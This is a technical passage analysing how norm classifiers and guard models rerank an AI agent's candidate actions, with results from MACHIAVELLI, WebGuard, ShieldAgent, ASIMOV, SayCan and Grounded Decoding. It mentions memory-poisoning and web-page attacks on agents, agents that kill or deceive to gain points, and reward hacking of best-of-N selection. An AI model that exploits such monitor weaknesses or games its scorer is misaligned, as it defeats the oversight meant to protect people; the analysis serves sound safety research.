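Mujtaba and colleagues accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer violations. They argue that false alarms pose little risk in these games because they make the agent more cautious. That is reasonable as long as the agent has other harmless choices left. But a reranker that discarded every choice flagged by any of the ten violation classifiers would remove many harmless ones. If the classifiers made their errors independently, it would remove about 70% of harmless choices. The errors surely overlap, so the real share is lower.

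Precision also depends on the generator. If v is the share of violations among the candidates and f is the share of harmless candidates that the classifier flags, then

Precision = vR / (vR + (1 − v)f)

For the trespassing classifier, f is about 0.065. With one violation per 200 candidates, the formula gives a precision of 7%. If one candidate in ten were a violation, precision would be 62%. So if the generator rarely proposes anything harmful, most of the candidates the reranker rejects are harmless.

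Mujtaba and colleagues trained each classifier on equal numbers of violations and harmless choices, because it would otherwise learn to label almost everything harmless. Its probabilities are therefore correct only if half of all choices are violations. In that case, an output of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a choice is a violation. If there are 200 harmless choices for every violation, the same output means odds of 9 to 200, or a probability of about 4%. A developer who compares the output with a fixed threshold should correct for this. The correction doesn't change how a single classifier ranks the candidates.

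A classifier's scores can put candidates in a useful order even when its precision is low. Mujtaba and colleagues tested an agent that picked its actions using only the classifiers' scores, without a threshold. It planned or threatened harm 47% as often as an agent choosing at random, although the classifier for such harm has a precision of only about 12%. It treated others unfairly 90% as often as the random agent, compared with 23% for an agent that used the benchmark's true labels. The fairness classifier was right only 67% of the time, so it probably often put the candidates in the wrong order.

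### Scorers for agents that use websites and tools

Agents that operate websites need a scorer that can predict what a click will do. The scorer checks each action before the agent carries it out, and developers often call it a *guard model* or guardrail.

Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025) collected 4,939 actions from 193 websites for *WebGuard*. Trained annotators sorted the actions into three risk levels. Safe actions, such as following a link, have no lasting effect. Low-risk actions, such as adding an item to a cart, have minor consequences that the user can reverse. High-risk actions, such as sending an email or deleting an account, are hard to undo or affect other people. The scorer receives the state of the page, the proposed action and the definitions of the three levels, and returns one level.

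The table shows results for social and entertainment websites, the largest test set. Each prompted model's results are for the input format (a screenshot or a text version of the page) that gave the higher accuracy.

| Scorer | Correct level | High-risk actions recognised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, prompted | 57.5% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 69.2% | 41.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, prompted | 65.6% | 34.4% |
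| o3, prompted | 68.1% | 32.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned | 75.2% | 66.8% |

GPT-4o mini had the lowest accuracy but recognised more high-risk actions than the other prompted models. The two models that reason at length before answering recognised the fewest, and Zheng and colleagues think that such models underestimate risk. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, did best after training on nearly 2,000 of the labelled actions, none of them from social or entertainment sites. On unfamiliar websites of a kind it had trained on, it recognised 90.2% of high-risk actions. Zheng and colleagues want a recall close to 100%, since a model with 95% recall still misses one high-risk action in twenty.

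The models also raised false alarms. They often rated a "Checkout" button as high-risk, although clicking it doesn't necessarily place an order. They did the same with individual steps of a passport application, where only the final "Submit" has a lasting effect. Both errors suggest that the models judge a click by the words on the page without working out its effect.

These labels also measure how much is at stake rather than whether people would approve, which limits their use in a norm-based reranker. Posting a public review is high-risk whether the review is honest or malicious. An agent that always chose the lowest-risk action would avoid sending any email, even one its user asked for. The levels are better suited to deciding when the agent should ask its user for permission.

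Other guard models check actions against explicit rules. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses a language model to turn policy documents into precise rules, grouped by the type of action they concern. When an agent tries to delete data, for example, the system looks up the rules about deletion. It uses tools to determine whether each condition in a rule is true, such as whether the user gave consent, and then runs code to check the rule. The system uses a learned weight for each rule to compare a probability for taking the action with one for not taking it. If the first is high enough relative to the second, the system labels the action safe. Otherwise, it reports which rules the action breaks.

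Chen and colleagues tested ShieldAgent on records of a web agent's actions. The unsafe records came from attacks that planted bad examples in the agent's memory or manipulated the web pages. They compared ShieldAgent with GPT-4o, which received the full policy in a single prompt.

| Scorer and type of attack | Accuracy | False alarms on safe records | Seconds per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, attack on memory | 73.3% | 7.6% | 6.3 |
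| ShieldAgent, attack on memory | 90.4% | 5.6% | 31.1 |
| GPT-4o, attack on web pages | 75.8% | 6.6% | 6.7 |
| ShieldAgent, attack on web pages | 91.7% | 4.0% | 33.8 |

The 90.1% recall in the paper's abstract is the share of broken rules that the system identified, not the share of unsafe records it caught. The benchmark pairs each safe record with one unsafe record per type of attack, so each test was probably half safe and half unsafe. If so, ShieldAgent caught an estimated 86% to 87% of the unsafe records and GPT-4o caught 54% to 58%. These tests contain far more unsafe behaviour than an agent would normally produce. If only one record in 100 were unsafe, about 85% of ShieldAgent's alarms would be false.

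The time ShieldAgent takes is also a problem for reranking. Chen and colleagues designed it to check the one action an agent has chosen, so a reranker with five candidates would have to run five checks at every step, or at least look up five sets of conditions.

For robots, the most relevant results come from the second version of the ASIMOV benchmark. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) wrote 319 scenarios from real hospital injury reports, each with a possible action. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth, and the possible action is for the robot to tell the grandmother. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 92.3% accuracy at picking the most likely injury from four options. The top models were right 74% of the time about how the action would change the risk, and 66% of the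 time about how severe the injury would be after the action.

The two lower accuracy figures are the relevant ones for a reranker, since it has to compare actions. But they count all mistakes equally, even though mistaking a reduced risk for an eliminated one is a much smaller error than missing an increase in risk.

Jindal and colleagues also tested whether models account for a particular robot's limits. They gave each model an image and a rule, such as a maximum weight per arm, and asked it to point to the objects the robot could safely handle. The models pointed to at least one forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases. This is harder than scoring a given action, because the model has to produce the answer itself. All the models improved with more time to reason, but a robot often has to decide quickly. The smaller, faster models that could run on the robot itself were generally worse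 at recognising risks.

The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may score higher. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, Google introduced another test, ASIMOV-Agentic, with its Gemini Robotics 2 release in July 2026. *ARC* notes that such tests do not establish what a specific robot is authorised to do at a specific site. For example, opening a medicine cabinet may be fine for a robot in a pharmacy but not for the same robot in a hospital corridor. The norm model can account for this only if its input includes the site's permissions.

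## Rules for combining the task score with the norm score

Once every candidate action has a task score and a norm score, the reranker needs a rule for choosing one action based on both. Given the same scores, different rules can select a harmful action, a useless one or a sensible compromise.

Suppose the household robot has to clean the living room floor while the owner's father is asleep on the sofa, and the generator proposes three next steps:

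| Candidate | Task score (t) | Norm score (n) |
|---|---|---|
| A: Vacuum the room now | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| B: Sweep quietly around the sofa with a broom | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| C: Wait until the father wakes up | 0.05 | 0.99 |

The task scores are the generator's probabilities, so they add up to 1. The norm score is the estimated probability that the step is acceptable. Most people would presumably prefer B, which gets some of the cleaning done and lets the father sleep.

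### Five rules applied to the same scores

The table below covers five rules, with two versions each of the penalty and the product. Columns A, B and C show the values that each rule compares, and the rule picks the candidate with the highest value.

| Rule | Value of a candidate | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | t, but only if n ≥ 0.5 | out | 0.15 | 0.05 | B |
| Highest norm score | n | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.99 | C |
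| Flat penalty | t, minus 10 if n < 0.5 | −9.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 | B |
| Proportional penalty | t − 10 × (1 − n) | −6.20 | −0.85 | −0.05 | C |
| Product | t × n | 0.240 | 0.135 | 0.050 | A |
| Product with a power | t × n² | 0.072 | 0.122 | 0.049 | B |
| Mixture | 0.5 × P_task + 0.5 × P_norm | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.48 | C most likely |

The threshold rule picks B for any threshold above 0.30 and up to 0.90. It uses only the order of the task scores, so their scale doesn't matter. LaMDA used this rule to choose its replies. The drawback is the sudden jump at the threshold. If a different wording raised A's norm score from 0.30 to 0.51, A would pass and be chosen, because the rule treats 0.51 and 0.99 alike. Taking the highest norm score avoids the jump, but then the robot waits whenever waiting is the least objectionable option.

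Hendrycks and colleagues used the flat penalty in their agent for Jiminy Cricket. In the terms used here, their formula is

Q′ = Q − γ · 1[n < τ]

where Q is the action value, τ is the threshold, and 1[n < τ] equals 1 if the norm score is below the threshold and 0 otherwise. They set γ to 10, which in practice bans every action the classifier flags. A penalty only works as a ban if it exceeds the gap between the task scores. In the example, A leads B by 0.65, so a penalty of 0.5 would leave A in first place. In a game that awards 50 points for one move, a penalty of 10 might not be enough either. The flat penalty and the threshold rule also part ways when every candidate is below the threshold. All the candidates then lose the same amount, and the one with the highest task score wins as if there were no norm model.

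The proportional penalty left more harm than the flat one in Jiminy Cricket, with an average Immorality of 2.42 against 1.90, although it seems fairer because it subtracts more from worse actions. In the example, it also picks B only when γ is between 1.08 and 1.11. A wins below that range and C wins above it. A developer who slowly raises the weight on norms will probably see the robot go straight from vacuuming next to the sleeping father to doing nothing.

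This happens with any weighted sum of the two scores, because a candidate can only win if it beats every blend of the other candidates. A blend of 13% A and 87% C would have a task score of 0.15, the same as B's, and a norm score of 0.898, just below B's 0.90. If B's norm score were 0.89, no value of γ would select it, although the threshold rule still would.

The product rule multiplies the task score by the norm score raised to a power b:

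value = t × n^b

With b = 1 the robot vacuums. The choice moves from A to B when b exceeds ln(0.80/0.15) / ln(0.90/0.30), or about 1.5, and from B to C when b exceeds about 11.5. B is chosen over a much wider range than with the proportional penalty because the product compares ratios. Going from 0.30 to 0.90 triples the norm score, while going from 0.90 to 0.99 raises it by only a tenth. This is useful because norm models' scores are rarely precise enough to separate 0.90 from 0.99 reliably. If b is a whole number, n^b is the probability that b independent judges would all approve if each approves with probability n, so raising b is like requiring unanimous approval from a larger panel.

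If the task score is the probability of an exact text, the product depends on how the generator words its proposals. Suppose the generator had four equally likely ways of saying "vacuum the room now". Each would have a task score of 0.20 and a product of 0.06, so the rule would choose B, whose product is 0.135. The robot would behave better, but only because the generator had split one action into four texts. Splitting can also lower the product for each wording of a good action, so that a worse action is chosen.

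The mixture rule treats both scores as probability distributions over the candidates and averages them with a weight α between 0 and 1:

π(a) = (1 − α) · P_task(a) + α · P_norm(a)

Mujtaba and colleagues use this rule for their MACHIAVELLI agents, where π(a) is the probability of selecting action a. They get P_norm by applying softmax to the classifier's raw outputs, with the sign reversed so that likely violations get low probabilities. With one classifier, this is the same as dividing each candidate's odds, n / (1 − n), by the sum of all the candidates' odds. The odds for A, B and C are 0.43, 9 and 99, so P_norm is 0.004, 0.083 and 0.913. Converting scores to odds greatly exaggerates the difference between 0.90 and 0.99. C becomes the most likely choice once α exceeds about 0.45, and B is not the most likely choice at any α.

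Drawing an action from a mixture is equivalent to sampling, at each step, from the norm distribution with probability α and from the task distribution otherwise. At α = 0.5, the robot in the example still vacuums 40% of the time. The mixture makes unacceptable actions rarer but doesn't rule them out, so an agent will probably take some of them over a long task.

The same α can also have different effects in different tasks. Mujtaba and colleagues use another softmax to turn the agent's Q-values into P_task, and the result depends on the scale of the rewards. Q-values of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the game's rewards were ten times larger, the Q-values would be 20, 10 and 0, and the first action would have a probability above 0.9999. An agent with the same α would then be much less likely to choose the other two actions.

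### How SayCan multiplies usefulness by feasibility

SayCan, the kitchen robot that scores every skill on a fixed list, uses the plain product, but its second factor is feasibility instead of acceptability. Ahn and colleagues state the assumption that justifies multiplying, so readers can check whether the same argument would work for norms. At every step, the robot carries out the skill with the highest product of language model probability and affordance, until that skill is "done". The affordance is the probability that the robot can carry out the skill in its present situation, and the software estimates it again at every step from the robot's current observations. The language model's prompt contains 17 worked examples followed by the user's request. In each example, a person asks how the robot would do something and the robot answers with numbered steps. The main experiments used PaLM,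 which has 540 billion parameters.

For example, suppose someone who has spilled a drink asks the robot for help. The language model may rate "pick up the sponge" as a likely step, but that skill's affordance is close to 0 when no sponge is in view, so the robot chooses "find a sponge" instead. Once the robot is in front of the sponge, the affordance of picking it up rises, and the robot chooses that skill next.

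The affordances come from reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 if a skill succeeds and 0 if it doesn't, so the learned value of a situation estimates the probability of success. Ahn and colleagues had to adjust these values by hand. For picking up objects, they treat values of 0.2 or less as 0 and values of 0.5 or more as 1, and scale linearly in between, so a value of 0.35 becomes an affordance of 0.5. They assume that putting an object down is always possible. The affordance of going somewhere depends on the distance, with a limit of 100 metres, so it hardly varies within a kitchen. "Done" gets a fixed affordance of 0.1 so that the plan ends if nothing else is feasible. Most of the useful information therefore comes from the skills for picking up objects.

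The robot was tested on 101 requests, ranging from "let go of the coke can" to tasks that needed more than ten skills in a row. An attempt counted as a success if two of three judges agreed. In a copy of an office kitchen, the robot planned correctly in 84% of cases and carried out the task in 74%. In the real kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%.

Without the affordances, the robot chose the skill with the highest language model probability, and the share of correct plans in the copied kitchen fell from 84% to 67%. The affordances therefore halved the number of planning failures. The difference was largest in the 11 requests that tested whether the robot takes its current state into account, for example by starting it partway through a task. SayCan planned 7 of these correctly, and the version without affordances planned 2. Both versions planned 93% of the 15 plainly worded commands correctly.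 The language model caused 65% of SayCan's remaining errors. On the longest tasks, it often chose "done" too early, for example after the robot had brought one of two objects.

The argument for multiplying is short. The researchers want the probability that a skill makes progress on the user's request. They assume that a skill that succeeds makes progress with the probability given by the language model, and that a skill that fails makes no progress. Therefore

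P(progress) ∝ P(skill succeeds) × P(skill is the right next step)

The assumption about failure is nearly true in a kitchen. If the robot fails to grip the sponge, the sponge usually stays where it was and the robot can try again.

### Why the argument doesn't carry over to norms

Multiplying by a norm score can be justified in the same way only if unacceptable actions make no progress on the task, which is usually false. Vacuuming cleans the floor just as well when it wakes somebody up. In the bank robbery game that Al Nahian and colleagues built, shooting the robber ends the robbery, and the violent route is shorter.

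The product n × t can still be read as a candidate's expected value if an acceptable action is worth its task score and an unacceptable one is worth nothing. But this treats a violation as a wasted step, which sets the robot back very little. That is why the product ranks vacuuming above B, despite a 70% chance that vacuuming is unacceptable, when its task score is five times as high.

A more realistic version gives a violation a cost h:

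value = n × t − (1 − n) × h

The plain product is the special case h = 0. In the example, A scores highest until h reaches about 0.18, B from there to 0.95, and C above that. The penalty h is on the same scale as the task score, so h = 0.95 means that a violation is about as bad as a nearly certain useful step is good. With this formula, the developer has to decide how bad a violation is. Ideally h would differ between actions, because a norm score of 0.30 doesn't show whether the action is rude, like vacuuming at the wrong time, or deadly, like producing a cloud of toxic gas.

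The ranges of the two factors also matter. Norm scores between 0.01 and 0.99 can change the ratio between two candidates by a factor of at most 99, but a confident generator may assign one action a probability thousands of times higher than another's. If it gave vacuuming a probability of 0.999 and sweeping 0.0002, vacuuming would still have the higher product with a norm score of 0.01 against 0.99 for sweeping. Reversing this ranking would require b to be about 1.9 or higher. The product therefore works worst when the generator strongly favors an unacceptable action, which is when the agent most needs a norm model.

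SayCan has less trouble with this because its affordances can be exactly 0. A skill with an affordance of 0 can't win, however high a probability the language model gives it, so the product includes a veto. Classifiers rarely output exactly 0, so a developer who wants to keep the product could add a veto by rounding low norm scores down to 0, as Ahn and colleagues do with low values for picking up objects. This would combine the product with a threshold.

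Multiplying the task score by the norm score gives good results when the unacceptable action has a very low norm score and the task scores are similar. In the first household robot example, mixing bleach with ammonia cleaner has a product of 0.34 × 0.04 = 0.014, while carrying the cups to the kitchen has a product of 0.21 × 0.94 = 0.197.

### Multiplying token by token

SayCan needs a complete list of skills. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Grounded Decoding*, apply the product while the language model is still writing the command, so the robot can use commands that aren't on any list. At each point, the software chooses the next token w with the highest value of

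p_LLM(w | instruction, text so far) × p_G(text so far + w | state)

The first factor is the language model's probability for the token. The second is a *grounding function*, which scores the partial command given the robot's current situation. This function can itself be a product of several factors, such as scores for affordance, safety and the user's preferences.

In the experiments with a safety factor, a robot arm packed objects into boxes on a simulated tabletop. Knives and red boxes represented hazards. If the command contains the word "red" or "knife", the safety factor is ε, a number close to 0, and otherwise it is 1 (before scaling). Huang and colleagues use ε instead of 0 so that the product doesn't become 0 for every command. The preference factor varies less. It is 0.5 for commands that mention an object the user prefers and 0.1 for the rest.

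Because ε is above zero, a forbidden object always keeps some probability. Suppose ε is 0.001 and the language model gives "red" a probability of 0.9. The product is 0.0009, which is still higher than the score of any alternative whose language model probability and affordance multiply to less than that. The robot would put the food in the red box if, for example, it couldn't reach any other box. The method has no option to refuse the task or ask for help. The researchers describe the rule as a hard constraint, but it only greatly lowers a forbidden object's score.

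Three tasks included the safety factor, and the robot attempted each one 20 times. The table shows how often it succeeded while respecting the added requirements. *Greedy* means the software keeps only the best token at each step, unlike beam search.

| Task | Language model alone | Grounded Decoding, greedy | Grounded Decoding, beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pack the objects into the brown box | 5% | 100% | 90% |
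| Pack the objects into the boxes | 5% | 75% | 70% |
| Pack me a picnic box | 20% | 100% | 95% |

The improvement is large, but the safety factor doesn't account for all of it. The language model alone had no access to the state of the table, so some of its failures came from naming objects that weren't there or couldn't be moved. The paper doesn't report a version with the affordance factor but without the safety factor, which would have separated the two effects. Greedy and beam search differ by one or two attempts out of 20.

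The safety factor's task is also easier than a norm model's, because it matches the same words that define the hazard. This makes it almost an oracle scorer. Such a rule would miss a knife if the command referred to it as "the sharp one".

Replacing the rule with a learned norm model would be difficult because the model would have to score unfinished sentences, and "Pick up the" is neither acceptable nor unacceptable. Huang and colleagues solved this problem for affordances by also training the network that controls the arm on partial commands. Norm models are trained on whole sentences, and the end of a sentence can reverse a judgment. Delphi, for example, rates killing a bear as wrong but killing one to save a child as acceptable. A token-by-token product might steer the generator away from "kill" before it could write the reason. Beam search would help only if the partial command stayed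 in the beam until the reason appeared.

Huang and colleagues' derivation of the product also assumes that, given the command, the state of the room and the user's instruction are independent, so the grounding function can ignore the instruction. That is reasonable for feasibility, because whether a mug is within reach doesn't depend on what the user asked for. But the assumption can fail for norms, because acceptability often does depend on the request. Throwing away a letter is fine if its owner asked the robot to do it and wrong if a visitor did. A norm factor would therefore need the instruction as an input.

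The main benefit of working token by token is speed. On the tasks where Huang and colleagues compared the methods, SayCan succeeded 64% of the time, Grounded Decoding with beam search 60%, and Grounded Decoding with greedy search 50%. Compared with the greedy version, SayCan processed about 114 times as many tokens and beam search 4.3 times as many. The safety rule in these experiments takes almost no computation, so much of this speed advantage could disappear if a large norm model had to score every plausible next token.

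### Mixing distributions in ten MACHIAVELLI games

Mujtaba and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements of the mixture rule. They trained one agent per game to collect as many points as possible, without any ethical constraint. At test time, they left the agent unchanged and mixed its action probabilities with those of their classifiers, a method called *test-time policy shaping*. They used the ten of the benchmark's 30 test games with the widest range of violations.

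The table uses the benchmark's usual scales, on which random play scores 100 for violations.

| Agent | Points | All violations |
|---|---|---|
| Unshaped | 29.7 | 162 |
| Mixture, α = 0.2 | 19.2 | 106 |
| Mixture, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 |
| Mixture, α = 1 (classifier only) | 11.9 | 95 |
| Oracle scorer | 13.1 | 82 |
| Random play | 12.0 | 100 |
| Penalty during training | 27.7 | 106 |

At α = 1 the agent chooses by norm score alone and earns no more points than random play. The oracle scorer does little better, so accurate norm scores don't help an agent make progress if it ignores the task score. At α = 0.5 the agent commits 62 points fewer violations than the unshaped agent, which the researchers present as one of their main results, but exactly as many as an agent that picks options at random.

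Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the norm scores produced only a small part of this drop. To show that shaping works in both directions, Mujtaba and colleagues also steered the unshaped agent *towards* violations:

| α | Violations when avoiding them | Violations when seeking them | Points when avoiding them | Points when seeking them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 106 | 108 | 19.2 | 19.3 |
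| 0.4 | 102 | 109 | 16.7 | 17.1 |
| 0.6 | 99 | 110 | 14.9 | 15.6 |
| 0.8 | 96 | 110 | 13.0 | 14.4 |

At α = 0.2, violations fall from 162 to 108 even though the classifiers push the agent to commit more of them. This is probably because any interference disrupts the agent's skilled pursuit of points, which also causes much of its harm. The agent then plays more like a random one, with violations near 100 and fewer points. The researchers don't discuss this comparison. They suggest that violations rose less than expected because the unshaped agent already committed so many, but the total was well below the unshaped agent's.

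The classifiers clearly affect the behavior they target. At α = 0.8, an agent steered away from deception scored 71 for deception, while an agent steered towards it scored 159. For killing, the scores were 74 and 144. The totals change much less because each shaped agent targets only one kind of behavior, and the table averages the totals of all these agents. The oracle also targeted one kind at a time, which is why its total is still 82 despite perfect labels.

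The training penalty, which comes from an earlier agent by Pan and colleagues, lowers the Q-values of harmful actions while the agent learns the game. This agent commits as many violations as the mixture at α = 0.2 but earns 27.7% of the points instead of 19.2%. An agent trained with the penalty can look for another route to the points, whereas test-time shaping overrides single moves in a plan that may depend on them. Applying the mixture at α = 0.2 to the agent trained with the penalty lowered its score by about nine points and its violations by less than two. Developers who can retrain their agent would probably do better with the penalty, at least in these games. Test-time shaping is useful when they can't retrain it or when the rules change often.

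The unshaped agent's results also vary widely between games. Its average of 162 for killing has a standard deviation of 190 across the ten games, so a few games probably account for much of that average. The reduction in violations for stealing, spying and trespassing was not statistically significant at either α = 0.5 or α = 1.

Mujtaba and colleagues also compared their agents with a language model that simply chose from the list of options. They used the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, a small model from 2023, instead of the original benchmark's GPT-4 because anyone can download LLaMA 2. It earned 12.8% of the points with a violation score of 104, or 12.4% and 97 when the prompt told it to behave morally. It earned barely more points than random play, so it is a weak baseline, and the comparison is little evidence of how current models would do.

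Targeting one behavior can increase another. Across the agents, the scores for killing and for physical and non-physical harm tended to fall as those for deception and spying rose, and vice versa. The researchers think this reflects the games, where the alternative to a serious violation is often a milder one, such as lying to a guard instead of killing him. A norm score that measures only killing would not penalize the lie. That is often a good exchange, but a norm score that measures only deception would favor killing the guard over lying to him.

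Including every behavior in the norm score requires a weight for each. Mujtaba and colleagues average the distributions from the different classifiers, so lying counts as much as killing. In their tests with pairs of behaviors at α = 0.5, the targeted violations ended up between 88 and 100, compared with 79 to 89 when the agent targeted the same behaviors one at a time. Averaging dilutes each classifier's influence, and an option that one classifier scores very low can still get a fairly high probability if the other scores it high. A separate threshold for each grave behavior would avoid this, but such classifiers produce many false alarms when violations are rare.

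## What choosing among N candidates can and cannot achieve

A rule for combining scores can work only if the candidate set contains an acceptable action and the norm model scores it as acceptable. Drawing more candidates makes the set more likely to contain an acceptable action, but it doesn't make the norm model more accurate, and it creates more chances for a scoring error to decide the outcome.

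### Coverage with a perfect norm model

If the norm model is never wrong, the agent fails only when all N independent draws are unacceptable. Its success rate is therefore the coverage, 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the probability that a single draw is acceptable. With p = 0.05, ten draws give a coverage of 40% and thirty give 79%. Reaching 95% takes 5 draws when p is 0.5, 59 when it is 0.05 and 299 when it is 0.01. For small p, the number of draws needed to reach 95% is roughly 3/p.

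Long tasks need higher coverage at each step. Five draws at p = 0.6 give a coverage of 0.99, but if the steps are independent, an agent that takes 100 steps would have an acceptable candidate at every step in only 36% of its runs. Eleven draws per step would raise that to more than 99%. When p is this high, drawing more candidates fixes the problem with little extra compute.

It is a much weaker fix when p varies between situations. Suppose p is 0.1 in half of the situations and 0 in the other half, so the average is still 0.05:

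| Acceptable rate | N = 1 | N = 10 | N = 30 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 in every situation | 5% | 40% | 79% | 100% |
| 0.1 in half, 0 in the other half | 5% | 33% | 48% | 50% |

The two generators look the same with one draw per situation, so a developer who measures only how often single draws are acceptable can't predict what thirty draws would achieve. The developer can find out by drawing many candidates in each test situation and counting the situations in which none is acceptable. Variation between situations always lowers coverage for a given average acceptance rate, because each extra draw helps less than the one before. The robot movements in *PlanDiv* tended to fail in the same situations, so they resemble the second row more than the first.

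A rate of exactly 0 is an idealization, since a language model gives almost any sentence some probability. The difference between 0 and a tiny rate rarely matters in practice, because 95% coverage at p = 0.0001 would take about 30,000 draws. Top-p sampling and beam search can also make the rate exactly 0 by cutting off unlikely text.

### Prohibitions and positive duties

The size of p depends partly on the kind of norm. A prohibition rules out a few actions and allows the rest. If the household robot must not wake the owner's father, it can still carry cups, fold blankets, wipe the table or wait, so most generators will propose something acceptable. A positive duty rules out nearly every action. If the father collapses, the robot has to call for help, and a generator that has been proposing cleaning steps for an hour may well propose five more cleaning steps.

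Coverage is then 0, and the norm scores may not show it. A norm model that takes only the action as input would give "carry the cups to the kitchen" a high score, because there is nothing wrong with carrying cups. All five candidates would pass the threshold, and the robot would tidy up instead of calling an ambulance for a man who needs one. To catch this, the norm model has to take the situation as input and account for what the action leaves undone.

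Jiminy Cricket contains a little evidence on duties, because its labels also cover good acts, such as saving a life. In an appendix, Hendrycks and colleagues report that their filtered agent harmed itself less than the unfiltered one, and that human experts' solutions contained more good acts towards others. But the experts also got much further in the games, and good acts are rarer than bad ones, so these results are weak evidence of how well filtering handles duties.

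### A filter that makes mistakes

Real norm models let some unacceptable actions through and reject some acceptable ones. Let t be the share of acceptable candidates that pass the filter and f the share of unacceptable ones that pass. Suppose p = 0.1, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1. Out of 1,000 draws, 100 are acceptable and 90 of those pass. The other 900 are unacceptable, and 90 of those pass too. Only half of the passing candidates are acceptable. In general, the odds that a passing candidate is acceptable are

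p / (1 − p) × t / f

N doesn't appear in this formula, so with 10,000 draws, 900 candidates of each kind would pass and the odds would still be even. The table shows how much the result depends on the generator when t = 0.9 and f = 0.1.

| Acceptable rate p | Share of passing candidates that are acceptable |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8% |
| 0.1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 90% |
| 0.9 | 99% |

These values of t and f are realistic. The classifiers that Mujtaba and colleagues trained for MACHIAVELLI have an average accuracy of 88.8% and an average recall of 89.6%. Accuracy is close to t because, for most behaviors, nearly all choices in the data are harmless, and f is 1 minus recall.

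Drawing more candidates does make the agent act more often. Suppose it picks at random among the candidates that pass the filter and does nothing when none pass. With p = 0.1 and the same filter, a single draw passes 18% of the time, and the agent acts unacceptably in 9% of situations. With ten draws, at least one candidate passes 86% of the time, and the agent acts unacceptably in 43% of situations. The filter still helps, since an agent without one would act unacceptably in 90% of situations. But going from one draw to ten makes the agent both more useful and more harmful.

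To raise the share of acceptable actions, developers have to improve the filter or the generator. Reaching 99% at p = 0.1 would require t/f = 891, so if t stays at 0.9, the filter could pass only about one in 1,000 unacceptable candidates. Adding a second filter with the same error rates would multiply the odds by 9 again and raise the share to 90%, but only if the two filters make independent mistakes, which is unlikely for norm models trained on similar labels. A better prompt that raised p from 0.1 to 0.5 would also reach 90% with a single filter.

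The relevant t and f are those for the agent's current situation, not the averages over a test set. If a norm model's training data had no examples of mixing bleach with ammonia, and the model approves doing so in any wording, f is close to 1 in that situation, whatever it is elsewhere.

### When harmful candidates score better on the task

The odds rule assumes the agent picks at random among the candidates that pass. A reranker with a threshold instead picks the passing candidate with the highest task score, and unacceptable actions often have high task scores. For example, shooting the robber ends a bank robbery faster than talking to him, and vacuuming cleans better than sweeping.

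In the worst case, every unacceptable candidate has a higher task score than every acceptable one, so the agent does something unacceptable whenever at least one unacceptable candidate passes the filter. The probability that a given draw is unacceptable and passes is (1 − p) × f, or 0.05 when p = 0.5 and f = 0.1. By the coverage formula, the probability that this happens at least once in N draws is 1 − 0.95^N, which is 40% for ten draws and 79% for thirty.

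The table shows how often the chosen action is acceptable when p = 0.5, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, excluding cases where no candidate passes. In the middle column, task scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation for acceptable and unacceptable candidates, but the mean is one standard deviation higher for unacceptable candidates.

| N | Same task scores | Unacceptable ones score somewhat higher | Unacceptable ones always score higher |
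|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 90% | 87% | 84% |
| 10 | 90% | 78% | 60% |
| 30 | 90% | 67% | 21% |

With more candidates, picking the highest task score is more likely to select an action that the filter wrongly passed, because those actions tend to have the high scores. To keep the risk constant, f would have to fall roughly in proportion to 1/N. A developer who triples the number of candidates should therefore make the threshold stricter, which also rejects more acceptable actions.

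### Picking the highest norm score

A best-of-N reranker picks the candidate with the highest norm score and ignores task scores, so a high task score cannot make up for a low norm score. But the norm score is the action's true acceptability plus an error, and the candidate with the highest score tends to have both high acceptability and a large positive error. Economists call this the *winner's curse* in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who overestimated the item's value the most.

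Suppose true acceptability and the error both follow bell curves with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best of ten candidates has an average score of 2.2, of which 1.1 is true acceptability and 1.1 is error. The best of 100 has an average score of 3.5, again split equally. The score overstates the chosen candidate's acceptability, but that acceptability still rises as N grows.

The choice gets worse if the norm model gives some unacceptable actions high scores. Suppose it scores 99 draws in 100 correctly, and the true acceptability of those draws is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The remaining draw has a true acceptability of 0 (completely unacceptable), but the norm model scores it 1.

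| N | Average norm score of the choice | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| 30 | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.36 |

The true value peaks at about ten draws. With 100 draws, the agent does worse than if it had carried out the generator's first proposal. The norm scores don't reveal the decline because they keep rising.

Researchers who study chatbots call this *reward hacking* or overoptimization. To measure it, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed "gold" scoring model in place of human judges. They trained "proxy" scoring models on the gold model's judgments, selected responses using a proxy, and scored those responses with the gold model. As the selection became stronger, the gold score rose and then fell. When they fixed the training data at 90,000 examples and varied only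 the proxy's size, the curve changed smoothly enough for them to predict the peak gold score for each size.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that, under common conditions, the true score under best-of-N has at most one turning point as N grows. It can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it allows a steady rise, so it doesn't show that a given norm model will fail at large N. In practice, if the true score rises and then falls, there is only one peak to look for.

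### How far best-of-N can move the agent

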